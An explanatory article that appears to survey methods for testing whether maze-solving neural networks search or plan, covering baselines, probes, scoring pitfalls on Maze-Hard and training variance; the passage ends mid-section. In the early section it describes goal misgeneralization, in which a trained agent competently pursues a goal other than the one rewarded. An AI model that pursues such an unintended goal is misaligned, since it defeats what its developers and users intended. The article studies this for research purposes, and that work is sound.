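# How claims that maze-solving networks plan or search have been tested

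## Mazes, the networks that solve them, and the tools used to study them

Mazes are a standard test for path-finding programs, and in recent years researchers have also used them to study what neural networks learn. Training adjusts thousands or millions of numbers in a network until its outputs are right, but nobody specifies the method, so it has to be worked out afterwards. Some researchers have concluded that maze-solving networks plan, search for paths, or have learned an algorithm. Others have tested the same networks on slightly different mazes and found errors that the supposed algorithm would not make.

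Path search means computing a route by using the maze's connections beyond the next step, so that the answer changes correctly when a distant connection changes. A local heuristic picks a move, or marks a cell, from nearby or superficial features without working out the route. A solver can score highly with either, and one that does search may do so in an unexpected way. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 96% of a set of maze pictures, but did so by writing out possibilities at length in text. When the path grew too long for its text limit, the model gave up.

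Part of the interest in whether maze-solving networks search comes from AI safety. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated mouse to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top-right corner of its maze. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and ran to the corner. They call this goal misgeneralization, which means that a network keeps its skills in new conditions but applies them to a goal other than the one that training rewarded. They consider it potentially more dangerous than incompetence, which only causes accidents. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces the idea for such a test to a 2019 proposal by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. Whether the mouse searches matters because a network that can compute a route to any square could pursue a wrong goal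 competently in new mazes, while one that relies on habit should get lost more often. Reaching the corner is weak evidence of search, however, because in some mazes the mouse can get there just by moving up and right.

### Mazes as graphs

For finding a route, a maze is a graph, meaning a set of cells and the connections between them. Neighbouring cells are connected unless a wall separates them. A path is a sequence of cells, each connected to the next. A fork is a cell with more than one way to go without turning back.

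A perfect maze has no loops, so exactly one path joins any two cells. The usual algorithm starts with a grid of closed cells and moves randomly from cell to cell, removing a wall only when the cell behind it is unvisited and backtracking when no neighboring cell is unvisited. The result is a spanning tree. A perfect maze of 5×5 cells has 24 of the 40 possible openings. Closing any of them cuts the maze in two, and adding another creates a loop.

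*A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets* (Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes a software library that can add loops to a perfect maze by opening further connections at random with a chosen probability, a setting known as percolation. In a perfect maze, any route that never doubles back is the shortest, so a test on such mazes cannot distinguish a network that finds shortest paths from one that finds any path at all. With loops, some of these routes can be longer than others, so a test can distinguish the two networks, but a maze may also have several shortest paths when the answer key lists only one.

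In the picture mazes of *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples* (2021), the stated size counts the wall positions between cells as well as the cells. A "5×5" maze therefore has only 3×3 cells, and a "9×9" maze, the usual training size for recurrent networks, has 5×5.

### Solving a maze with and without search

Breadth-first search numbers the cells outward from the start. The start gets 0, its neighbours get 1, their unnumbered neighbours get 2, and so on until the goal has a number. Following the numbers back down from the goal gives a shortest path, even if the maze has loops. Depth-first search follows one branch as far as it goes, then backs up to the last fork with an untried exit and continues from there. It finds the only path in a perfect maze, but in a maze with loops it may return a longer path than necessary.

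Dead-end filling repeatedly deletes cells with only one open neighbour, except the start and goal, until no such cells remain. In a perfect maze, which has no loops, this leaves only the path. In other mazes loops also remain, because a cell on a loop always keeps at least two open neighbours. Each deletion depends only on a cell's immediate surroundings, but the result depends on the entire maze, since moving one distant opening can set off a different chain of deletions. Dead-end filling therefore counts as path search, even though no single step looks like planning. *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (2026) describes a trained solver that works this way on 30×30 mazes. It starts with every open cell switched on and switches off one dead-end cell per move, for at most 290 moves.

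Wall-following is unusual among the textbook methods because it is a local heuristic, by the definition above, yet always reaches the goal in a perfect maze if given enough time. The traveller keeps one hand on the wall and walks, using only information about the walls within reach. The route passes through many dead ends, and in a maze with loops the traveller may circle forever. Anyone who records only whether a network reaches the goal, and not the route it took, could mistake a wall-follower for a searcher.

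Three cruder heuristics come up again and again as rivals to path search:

- Move closer to the goal in a straight line. This does well where walls are few and gets stuck in any pocket that faces the goal.
- Head for a habitual corner, whatever the maze shows. This works for as long as the goal stays near that corner.
- Follow the corridor and guess at forks.

The corridor rule can get many steps right because a corridor has only one way forward. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on mazes in which no cell had more than two connections, so the only real decision was which way to leave the start. On new mazes of that kind, the network got this first step right 71.5% of the time and a randomly selected step along the path right 93.0% of the time.

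### Three kinds of network, by what goes in and what comes out

These networks all work in layers. Each layer takes in numbers and computes new ones for the next layer. The numbers a network computes on a given maze are called its activations.

The mouse network is a convolutional policy. In reinforcement learning, or training by reward, a policy is whatever maps a situation to an action. "Convolutional" means that each layer updates every point of a grid from a small patch around it. The version that Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million adjustable numbers. It takes an image of the maze and selects one of five actions: a step in one of four directions, or staying put. The game then moves the mouse and supplies a new image. The network never outputs a route, so any claim that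 it represents one internally must rest on its moves or its activations.

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, processes sequences of symbols. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, used a text format in which every cell has its own symbol. The network reads a list of the maze's connections in shuffled order (for example, cell 2,0 joins cell 3,0), followed by the start and the goal. It then writes the path one cell at a time, rereading what it has written so far. Nothing in the format shows that two cells lie side by side, so the network has to learn the grid's geometry in training and work out each maze's layout from the list. The paper's two best models had six layers and solved 96.6% and 94.3% of their test mazes.

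A recurrent maze network takes an image and returns an image of the same dimensions, with the path marked. What sets it apart is that it applies one block of layers over and over. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, write the basic design as

f(x; m) = h(rᵐ(p(x)))

where x is the maze image, p turns it into activations, r is the repeated block, m is the number of repetitions, and h turns the final activations into a verdict for each pixel, on the path or off it. In their improved version the block also receives a fresh copy of the maze at every repetition, so that the problem cannot fade as the activations change. The number m is free: a network trained with at most 30 repetitions can run for 2,000.

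### How far information travels in one pass

In a convolutional network with the common 3×3 patches, each layer combines information from a point and its immediate neighbours, so after L layers the output at a point can depend only on input up to L points away. If the network has too few layers, an opening in one corner of the maze cannot affect the output in the opposite corner, however long the network trains. Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2021) calculated in *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* that eight such layers span a 9×9 maze and twelve span a 13×13 maze. Accuracy kept rising past 20 layers, so reach alone does not explain why depth helps. The extra layers probably help because corridors wind, and following one takes more steps than crossing the maze in a straight line.

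Transformers escape this limit, since any position in the text can draw on any earlier one, and in some designs on later ones too. They have difficulty chaining connections, such as working out that A reaches C because A joins B and B joins C. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) worked out the limit for a simplified transformer whose task is to say which nodes of a graph are connected by a path. Each layer multiplies together three copies of what the network has established so far, so the reach can at most triple, to 3 steps after one layer, 9 after two and 3ᴸ after L. They proved that this limit is exact for networks with non-negative weights, and the two- and three-layer networks they trained were reliable only up to 9 and 27 steps, respectively. When too many of the training graphs exceeded the limit, training favoured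 a heuristic that only checked whether both nodes had many connections.

The theory is less tight for full transformers. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) show that no fixed number of layers can determine connectivity for graphs of every size, assuming some widely believed conjectures in complexity theory. It is enough to repeat a block of layers a number of times proportional to the logarithm of the input length. Their construction can handle any graph of up to 128 nodes with 32 layers, and about two billion nodes with 80. An 11×11 maze has about 128 cells. The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but not whether training finds them.

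Repetition lifts the limit because each round carries information further without adding parameters. The clearest demonstration is *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues, 2026), in which each cell of the network takes input only from the 3×3 block around it. With about 10,000 parameters, the network solved every test maze at three sizes, given 300 rounds for 13×13 mazes, 2,000 for 59×59 and 13,000 for 201×201.

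The limit applies to a single pass, but a policy or a path-writing transformer makes a new pass for every step. Either can therefore follow a long corridor using only information from nearby cells. At a fork, it may need information from many cells away to choose the right branch.

### Tools for testing what a network does

A baseline is the score that a simpler rule or network gets on the same mazes. Before concluding that a transformer searches, for instance, one would want to know how many of its test mazes the corridor rule solves by lucky guesses. A negative control is a matched test that should show no effect if the proposed explanation is right. If editing certain activations diverts the mouse because they hold the position of the cheese, then equally large edits to randomly chosen activations should leave it on course.

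The remaining tools need access to the activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the maze from them. Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained one probe for each possible wall and could redraw the maze from the activations at a single position in the text, the last one before the path begins. But information can be present in the activations without the network using it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends treating probe results only as hypotheses for further tests. Probes also have their own negative control, which *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) credits to Hewitt and Liang. Researchers train the same probe on shuffled labels, here walls assigned at random, and measure how much worse it does. If the gap is small, the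 probe may have memorised its examples. Even a large gap does not show that the network uses the information.

To settle that, researchers change the activations and observe how the output changes. Ablation removes activations or sets them to zero. Bansal and colleagues erased a recurrent network's activations after it had solved a maze, and the network solved the maze again using the copy of the image it receives at every round. Resampling, a less disruptive method, replaces some activations with those the same network produced on another maze. Mini and colleagues did this to activations that seemed to track the cheese's location. If they do track it, values from a maze with the cheese somewhere else should redirect the mouse. Values from a different maze with the cheese in the same place should not, so they serve as a negative control.

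All of this requires knowing which activations to change, and a network often spreads one fact over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that re-expresses activations as many features, few of them active at once, in the hope that each feature will stand for something recognisable. Earlier attempts to steer maze-solving transformers with probes had failed, but Spies and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features that stood for single connections in the maze. Setting one of these features to a high value could make the transformer write a path as if that connection existed, and setting it to zero could make it write as if the connection were absent, although adding connections worked better than removing them.

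## Stating the claim so that a simpler explanation could win

Before using any of these tools, a tester has to decide what the network is claimed to do and which simpler process could produce the same results. "The network plans its route" is too vague. One researcher might say it after finding a map of the maze in the activations, another after seeing the network reach the goal, and it is hard to name a result that would prove either of them wrong. A nine-cell maze is enough to show where the competing explanations differ.

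### A nine-cell maze worked by hand

The start is a1, the goal is c1, and lines mark the open connections.

```
a3 -- b3 -- c3
|           |
a2 -- b2 -- c2
|           |
a1 -- b1    c1
```

Breadth-first search assigns 0 to a1, 1 to b1 and a2, 2 to a3 and b2, 3 to b3 and c2, and 4 to c3 and c1. Following the numbers back down from c1 to a1 gives the route a1, a2, b2, c2, c1.

Straight-line greed always steps to the open neighbour nearest the goal. From a1 that is b1, where the rule gets stuck because a wall separates b1 from the goal at c1. A corner-seeker follows the same rule but aims at c3, wherever the goal is. Its first step is a tie, because b1 and a2 are equally far from c3, so suppose it breaks ties by going up. It then visits a2, b2 and c2, just as search does, but at c2 it turns up to c3 instead of down to the goal. A test that scored only first moves would mark it as entirely correct,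 and one that scored each step separately would mark three of its four steps as correct.

Dead-end filling can delete only b1. It returns the other eight cells, including the whole loop through a2, a3, b3, c3, c2 and b2, although the shortest route has five cells.

Closing the connection between b2 and c2 breaks the loop, so the maze becomes perfect and its only route is a1, a2, a3, b3, c3, c2, c1. Filling deletes b1 and b2 and leaves only those seven cells. Search and filling agree here and on every other perfect maze, so however many such mazes a network solves, its answers cannot show which of the two it resembles.

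The perfect version is also easier than it looks. A rule that merely checks whether the next cell has another exit, or is the goal, will avoid b1, then avoid b2, and get the entire route right. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) offers a measure of this kind of difficulty, called lookahead, which is how many steps past the start a solver must examine to know which first step is right. In symbols,

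L = min(|P|, maxᵢ |Sᵢ|)

where P is the path to the goal and the Sᵢ are the paths that leave the start another way and share nothing else with P. Here L is 1, because the wrong branch ends at b1. The paper found that graphs generated at random, without special care, typically have a lookahead of only 1 or 2. A high score on such graphs is weak evidence of search.

### Five claims and their rivals

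People who say that a network plans or searches may be making any of five claims. Each claim has its own strongest rival explanation, and a test is useful when the two predict different results.

| Claim about the network | Strongest rival | Where the two disagree |
|---|---|---|
| It solves mazes | A local heuristic happens to suit the test mazes | Mazes on which that heuristic fails |
| It represents where the goal is | It represents something that went with the goal in training, such as a corner | The same maze with the goal moved |
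| It represents the maze's connections | It keeps only a summary, such as how many openings each cell has | Two mazes with the same summary but different connections |
| It computes the route from them | It picks each step from nearby features and leaves the map unused | A distant change that alters which exit from a fork is right |
| Its procedure works at any size | Its procedure has a fixed reach that covers every maze in the test | Mazes that need more lookahead than the reach allows |

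The first claim is only about outputs, and failing it is weaker evidence against the other claims than it may seem. In *From Pixels to BFS*, Anthropic's Claude models did badly on maze pictures, often because they misread the walls. When the models were given the correct grid as text, Sonnet 4.6 went from 6% to 80% and Opus 4.7 from 31% to 90%. A tester who saw only the picture scores might have concluded that these models cannot find paths.

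Testing the second claim with a probe is difficult because the goal's position is already in the input, so a probe may succeed on almost any network whose early layers pass the picture along. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with a similar problem in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained probes on the network's activations to predict, for each square, from which direction the player would next step onto it and in which direction a box would next leave it. These probes did far better than the same kind of probe trained on the raw board, which suggests that the network had computed information about its future moves that a simple probe could not get from the board alone.

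For the third claim, Ye and colleagues describe a rival that does very well in ordinary tests. Their two-layer transformers, trained to say which nodes of a random 20-node graph are connected by a path, were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. On graphs made of two separate ten-node chains, they got nearly none completely right. The longest path in such a chain is nine steps, within the limit Ye and colleagues proved for two layers, so a lack of depth does not explain the failure.

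The same test is easy to build on a grid. Two rows of four cells can be connected either as one ring of eight or as two separate squares of four. Every cell has two openings in both versions, but only the ring connects the left half to the right. A network that only counts openings must therefore give the same answer for both. If a network gets both right, that rules out this particular explanation. If it gets one wrong, it may lack a map of the maze, or have one and fail to use it.

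The fourth claim is what most people mean by search. Closing b2–c2 in the nine-cell maze changes the correct exit from a2, but the rule that checks for another exit also handles this change, so a serious test has to change something farther away. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) chose such changes automatically. They made many small changes to chess positions and kept those that strongly affected the preferred move of a strong network but had little effect on a weaker one. These changes should affect look-ahead but mostly leave the output of shallow heuristics the same. The same method would suit mazes, with a smaller maze network as the weaker one.

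A finite set of mazes can refute the fifth claim but cannot prove it. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* describes a transformer that was trained on graphs with lookaheads up to 12 and could handle 13 and 14, but nothing larger. If the tests had stopped at 14, the paper could have reported that the model generalised beyond its training. Showing that the claim holds beyond the sizes tested requires an account of the mechanism that explains why size should not matter. For a transformer with a fixed number of layers and a single pass, the depth limits that Merrill and Sabharwal describe already count against the claim.

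### What counts as search, and as learning an algorithm

Two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a network searches, because they define the word differently.

The strictest definition of search in common use requires a system to compare candidate outputs or plans, looking for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. *Searching for Search* (2022), an essay on how one might detect search inside transformers, takes this definition from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper on AI safety. Bush and colleagues use a similar but slightly looser definition, in which an agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. Dead-end filling meets neither definition because it never forms or scores a candidate route. Breadth-first search also fits awkwardly, since it numbers cells and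 never compares two complete routes, yet hardly anyone would deny that it is search.

A looser definition accepts any computation of what can be reached from where. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* uses "search" in this sense. In the algorithm it describes, the network stores for each node a set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets. If node 3 is reachable from node 1 and node 5 from node 3, the next layer can add node 5 to the set for node 1. The network does this for all nodes at once and never needs to propose a route.

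In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) ask instead whether a network has learned an algorithm, which they define as a procedure that is correct, that people can interpret, and that scales to harder problems. A procedure can meet this definition whether or not it compares candidates.

Two example networks show how much the choice of definition matters. The first behaves exactly like dead-end filling, and the second merges reachable sets but stops working at a lookahead of 14. Under the strict definition, neither searches. Under the reachability definition, both do, the first at least on perfect mazes, where the path is what remains after filling. Under the third definition, the first has learned an algorithm if the task is perfect mazes but not if it includes loops, and the second fails because it does not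 scale. Knutson and colleagues gave the verdict "Partially" on a recurrent network that behaves much like dead-end filling.

Path search, as defined earlier, is closest to the reachability definition, but it also requires the answer to change correctly when the maze changes. This seems the most useful standard for mazes because an experimenter can test it by changing a connection, without first knowing how the network might store a plan. It doesn't cover whether the network weighs options against a goal, which matters to safety researchers.

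*Searching for Searching for Search* (2024) tries to define search broadly enough for everyone to accept. Its definition lets a search consider actions, outcomes or points in between, either singly or in groups. The paper concludes that this definition is useless because it is too broad to help identify search in a network. For example, a thermostat could count as searching over two options, up and down.

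"Learning an algorithm" is also ambiguous. Knutson and colleagues say that a network emulates an algorithm when it gives the same outputs, including the same wrong ones. A stronger claim is that the intermediate steps match too. On the perfect version of the nine-cell maze, filling and breadth-first search give the same answer through different steps. If filling handles all dead ends at once, it finishes in one round by deleting b1 and b2, whereas breadth-first search needs six rounds to reach c1. Filling also starts with every cell marked and removes some, while breadth-first search spreads out from the start cell. An experimenter can read a recurrent network's output after each repetition, and so can test for this difference even when the final answers are identical.

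A network can also contain a procedure without always acting on its result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that in a chess network, learned priors can override the network's look-ahead. A maze network might likewise compute the right route but still head for its usual corner. A wrong move would then refute a claim about the network's behavior, but not necessarily a claim about what it computes.

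Negative results from probes need similar care. *Searching for Search* points out that experimenters often test something narrower than the hypothesis they care about. If a linear probe finds no candidate routes, the network may not represent any, or it may represent them in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

### Retargeting the search

Some of the interest in these distinctions comes from a proposal for making AI safe. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth (2022) argued that with good enough tools for reading networks, researchers could align an AI (get it to pursue what people intend) by editing its goal directly. They would first find the AI's internal concept of whatever it ought to aim at, such as its user's intention, then find its internal search process and rewire it to aim at that concept.

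This method assumes that the AI has formed a suitable concept and has developed a general-purpose search process that can take different goals. The goal would then be stored separately from the machinery that finds a way to reach it. Wentworth acknowledges that either assumption could fail, and that the method does not seem robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

Several commenters on Wentworth's post doubted that the goal and the machinery can be separated so neatly. One gave the example of the chess engine Stockfish, which combines search with shortcuts specialised for winning. If its goal were instead to keep as many pawns as possible, those shortcuts would no longer help, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. Another made the same point about A*, a search algorithm that uses estimates of the remaining distance to choose where to look next. Changing the goal would mean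 changing the estimates too. Wentworth replied that some shortcuts depend on the environment and hardly at all on the goal. In a maze, for example, the shortest route would be a straight line if there were no walls, so straight-line distance can guide a search between any two points.

Mazes are therefore well suited to retargeting, but they also make it easy to mistake something simpler for it. A greedy rule that always moves to the open neighbour nearest the target in a straight line also has a goal slot. In the nine-cell maze with b2–c2 open, suppose this rule starts at a1, breaks ties by going up, and is given each of the other eight cells as a target. It reaches six of them and fails only for c1 and c2, where it wrongly turns into b1. An experimenter who tried only the other six would see perfect steering from a rule that evaluates only the next step. The informative targets are those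 for which the open neighbour nearest the target is a wrong turn.

Mini and colleagues could often draw the mouse to a chosen spot by editing the network's activations, which they described as retargeting the agent. They also wrote that they did not yet deeply understand how the rest of the network used those activations. One reader suggested that the activations might simply encode where the cheese is. If so, the edits support the second of the five claims but leave the fourth open, since a network that encodes the wrong location for the cheese could still move the mouse there by search or by a local heuristic.

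A later experiment tested retargeting and managed to steer the agent, but found no sign of planning. *Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* (2025) studied a transformer with about 5 million weights that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. Probes predicted the agent's next goal no better from its activations than from the raw game state, and using them to steer the agent failed. Changing the weights worked better. The experimenter retrained copies of the agent to pursue single rewards, such as killing cows, then transplanted the most-changed weights into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original to match the retrained copy at the new task.

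The post interprets these weights as reflexes tied to particular goals, but calls the evidence inconclusive. It found no shared location where one could write in an arbitrary goal.

The Sokoban network is nearly the reverse case. Bush and colleagues observed its plans forming, saw it replace a shorter route that would not work with a longer one, and changed its behaviour by editing the plans. This is much stronger evidence of planning than steering alone would be. But according to the Craftax post, Sokoban is not well suited to retargeting, so nobody has shown that the planner would work toward a different goal.

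## Scoring the mazes and finding out what a solver without search would get

After naming the rival explanation, a tester needs a score on which that rival would do badly. Several common scores are unsuitable. A rule that never searches does well on some of them, and under others, correct paths are counted as wrong.

### Step accuracy and whole-path accuracy

Suppose the path through a perfect maze has 40 steps and six forks, each with two ways forward. A solver that follows corridors and guesses at forks gets all 34 corridor steps right and, on average, three of the six fork steps, so its average step accuracy is 37/40, or 92.5%. It gets the whole path right only if all six guesses are right, which happens on average in one maze out of 2⁶ = 64, or 1.6%.

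In general, if the path has n steps and k forks, and fork i has bᵢ ways on, the guesser can expect

step accuracy = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ (1 − 1/bᵢ)

whole-path accuracy = Πᵢ (1/bᵢ)

Step accuracy depends on how densely the forks are spread, and whole-path accuracy on how many there are. Doubling the path to 80 steps and 12 forks leaves the guesser's step accuracy at 92.5% but cuts its whole-path accuracy to 1 in 4,096. (On a star-shaped graph, where the only fork is the centre, whole-path accuracy is just one over the number of arms.)

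The 92.5% also assumes that the solver is shown the correct path so far before each step, even after a wrong guess. A solver that must continue from its own output does much worse, because one wrong turn in a perfect maze takes it off the path permanently. If the forks come at every sixth step, the guesser gets only 27% of the cells right on average under this procedure. A result of "93% of steps correct" therefore means little without the procedure used to measure it.

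The same arithmetic works for solvers that do better than guess. For the 40-step path with six forks, shown the correct path so far and treating the forks as independent:

| Forks right | Steps right | Whole paths right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5% | 1.6% |
| 70% | 95.5% | 11.8% |
| 90% | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| 99% | 99.85% | 94.1% |

The whole range from guessing at forks to choosing almost perfectly takes up only the top 7.5 points of step accuracy. Whole-path accuracy shows these differences more clearly, but it can understate what a network has learned. A network that chooses correctly at 90% of forks still gets almost half of its paths wrong. If fork accuracy climbs steadily from 70% to 99% during training, whole-path accuracy jumps from 12% to 94%, which is easy to mistake for the sudden discovery of an algorithm.

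It is better to report accuracy at forks directly. If the network never errs in corridors, anyone can recover it from the step accuracy s:

fork accuracy = 1 − (n/k)(1 − s)

In *Lost in Aggregation*, Jiang, Luo and Meng (2026) tested three older chat models on 1,050 perfect mazes. They recorded the share of moves that were legal, the share of forks at which the model took the branch leading to the goal, and the share of mazes solved. They also classified the first error in each failed attempt, which a success rate alone would not show. Of these errors, 59% were wrong choices at forks, 39% were misreadings of which neighbouring cells were open, and only 1% were a wrong overall heading.

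### Which baselines to report

Any claim of search should come with the corridor rule's score on the same test mazes. The formulas above give this score exactly, without any training, but they have to be applied to each maze separately and the results averaged. If half the mazes have one fork and half have eleven, the guesser solves 25% of them, because it solves half of the one-fork mazes and almost none of the others. Applying the formula to the average of six forks would give 1.6%.

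A greedy rule based on straight-line distance is a stronger baseline than guessing. In its most useful form, it follows corridors and, at each fork, takes the exit nearest the goal. If that exit is right 70% of the time, the rule would solve about 12% of mazes like the one above, seven times as many as the guesser. How often the exit is right depends on the mazes, so the rule has to be run on them to find out. Jiang and colleagues always put the start and goal at opposite corners, so their mazes can't distinguish a solver that heads for the goal from one that heads for a particular corner out of habit.

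The remaining baseline is a network of similar size, trained on the same mazes, that makes a single pass. It shows how much repeated passes contribute. *Continuous Memory Machines* (Regan, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison on 39×39 mazes, with a budget of 10 million parameters per network. The paper's own design, a recurrent network with separate short-term and long-term memories, predicted 96.3% of moves and 61.6% of whole routes correctly. A non-recurrent transformer predicted 41.4% of moves and 0.7% of whole routes correctly.

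This doesn't show that repetition was enough, since a plain recurrent network in the same comparison got only 2.1% of whole routes right. A one-pass network also isn't strictly a solver without search, because with enough layers it can follow connections for some distance. But if it had matched the recurrent network, results on these mazes could not have shown that repeated processing helped.

A baseline also has to get the same help as the network. In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues had a simple program walk the corridors and consult the model only at forks. In one version, the program also walked back out of dead ends, and the prompt listed the branches that had already failed. This raised GPT-4o's success rate by up to 92 percentage points on mid-sized mazes. But a random chooser that avoided the listed branches would be doing a depth-first search and, given enough choices, would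 always reach the goal. The model's score in this version is evidence of planning only to the extent that it beats such a chooser.

### Maze-Hard: one accepted answer among thousands

Maze-Hard is a widely used set of 30×30 mazes, 1,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. It was released with the hierarchical reasoning model, a recurrent network whose internals are covered in a later section. The mazes have loops, and many have several shortest paths, but only the one labelled path for each maze counts as correct.

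*Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026) reports that a single maze can have between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰ shortest paths. If a path can pass an obstacle on either side without getting longer, and this happens in 14 separate places, there are already 2¹⁴ = 16,384 shortest paths. A solver that always found a shortest path, but chose among them at random, would almost always score zero.

Networks nevertheless match the labelled path in well over 80% of the test mazes, so they must be learning which of the shortest paths the labels use. In *Energy-Based Reasoners*, Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) reproduced every label by running breadth-first search and breaking ties between directions in a fixed order: down, left, right, up. Exact matching therefore tests whether a network has learned this order as well as whether it can find a shortest path.

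Chen and colleagues also measured how much a network's score drops when only the labelled path counts as correct. Their network assigns a number, called an energy, to its own internal state and repeatedly adjusts the state to lower that energy. It matched the labelled path in 87.4% of mazes. When they rescored the same outputs and accepted any shortest path, the figure rose to 94.1%, so more than half of the apparent failures were correct answers. Letting the network make five attempts and keeping the one with the lowest energy gave 88.3% and 94.8%, so the extra attempts helped far less than the change of scoring.

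The gap varies between networks, so adding seven points to older results would not correct them. *Loopholing All the Way* (2026) reports a language model that produced a valid solution for 77.7% of Maze-Hard mazes but the labelled solution for only 58.3%. Ranking networks by exact match may therefore place one that finds more valid solutions below one that reproduces the labelled solution more often.

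One remedy is to check the path itself. Etcheverry and colleagues, who built the cellular network described earlier, distinguish three standards. A valid path runs unbroken from start to goal without crossing a wall or branching, an optimal path is also as short as possible, and an exact path matches the label. With 128 attempts per maze, over 98% of their network's answers were valid, although only 88.1% were exact when it had trained on the original labels. Validity is the right test for a claim that a network finds paths, and optimality for a claim that it finds shortest paths. Exactness is necessary only for a claim that the network imitates the labelling program.

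Another remedy is to change the mazes. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (2026) introduced Maze-Unique, a set of 30×30 perfect mazes in which exact matching is fair because there is only one path to match. The average path is 119.75 cells long, slightly longer than in the original set. But as described earlier, different path-finding methods all give the same answer on perfect mazes, so accepting any shortest path in mazes with loops is a more informative way to test claims about search.

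Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, allowed for multiple shortest paths in both training and scoring. They sampled up to 512 shortest paths for each training maze and treated a cell as correct if it lay on any sampled path consistent with the network's choices so far. Their network reached 99.8% when any shortest path was accepted, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 87.4% for exact matching.

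### Rotated mazes with the wrong labels

Labelling only one shortest path per maze caused a bigger problem in training. A thousand mazes is a small training set, and the obvious way to enlarge it is to rotate and reflect the mazes, which gives eight versions of each. A labelled path that is rotated or reflected with its maze is still a shortest path, but it may not be the one the tie-breaking rule would choose.

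The problem arises even in an open room of four cells, with the start at the top left and the goal at the bottom right. The two shortest paths are down then right, and right then down. If the rule puts down first, the label is down then right. Reflecting the room across the diagonal that joins start and goal leaves the maze unchanged but turns the label into right then down. The training set then contains the same picture with two answers, and only one of them counts as correct in the test.

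Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, found this fault in the training code of the tiny recursive model, a two-layer network that refines its answer over many repetitions. The model's accuracy on Maze-Hard was 84.6% without rotations and reflections, but fell to 11.7% with the faulty labels. When Glass and colleagues recomputed the label of every transformed maze with the original tie-breaking rule, accuracy rose to 94.5%.

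Neither the model nor the mazes had changed, so the 11.7% is little evidence of whether this kind of network can find paths. It also doesn't show that the badly trained copy couldn't find them. That copy may have found shortest paths other than the labelled ones, or it may have mixed cells from several paths and produced none that worked. Rescoring its answers to accept any shortest path would distinguish these cases.

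Etcheverry and colleagues avoided the fault by turning off rotations and reflections when they used the original labels, and got 86.6%. When they recomputed the labels with breadth-first search for every transformed maze, they got 94.7%. They attribute the improvement to the new labels, but they also trained on eight times as many mazes. Glass and colleagues kept the original rule and gained 9.9 points, slightly more than the 8.1 points Etcheverry and colleagues gained, which suggests that the additional mazes account for much of the improvement.

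Three studies have reported scores between 94% and 95% on Maze-Hard, but the agreement is partly accidental. Chen and colleagues reached that score by counting more answers as correct, while the other two studies trained on more mazes and still required an exact match.

### How much one training run can differ from the next

A network starts training from random numbers, and different starting numbers can lead to very different solvers. Regan and colleagues trained each of their designs three times. The three runs of their own design got 90.7%, 71.3% and 22.8% of whole routes right, for a mean of 61.6%.

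The design it builds on, called the Continuous Thought Machine, averaged 37.4% over three runs, which scored 82.0%, 18.2% and 12.0%. Its best run beat two of the new design's three runs. Someone who trained each design only once would have had a two-in-nine chance of ranking the older one higher. The means differ by 24 points, with a standard error of about 30, so three runs of each design are too few to establish which is better.

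The move-by-move scores vary much less. For the same three copies of the new design, they were 99.1%, 97.9% and 91.9%. They also don't closely track the share of mazes solved. One run of each design got 97.9% of moves right, but one of them solved 71.3% of the mazes and the other 82.0%. The same number of mistakes leaves fewer mazes unsolved when the mistakes are concentrated in a few mazes.

When training stops can matter as much as the starting numbers. Glass and colleagues trained two copies of the tiny recursive model on corrected labels, and the 94.5% is the average of their best scores, 94.0% and 95.0%. By the end of training, one copy had fallen to 72.1% and the other to 93.8%. Using the test mazes to choose the best moment also inflates the result slightly, which could be avoided by choosing it on a separate set of mazes. Regan and colleagues instead reported their scores from the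 end of training.

Studying one trained copy is therefore not enough to claim that the architecture plans. If researchers find an algorithm in the 90.7% network, the 22.8% network may not contain it. The internal analysis needs to cover several copies, or the claim should name the one examined.

### Search spelled out in text

In the multimodal study *From Pixels to BFS*, GPT-5.5 solved 96% of 100 maze pictures, but its method was still unclear. The author, Alberto Rodríguez Salgado Gonzalo, ran the tests in March and April 2026. A maze counted as solved only if the model's answer correctly stated whether a path existed, gave its length and included one of the stored shortest paths.

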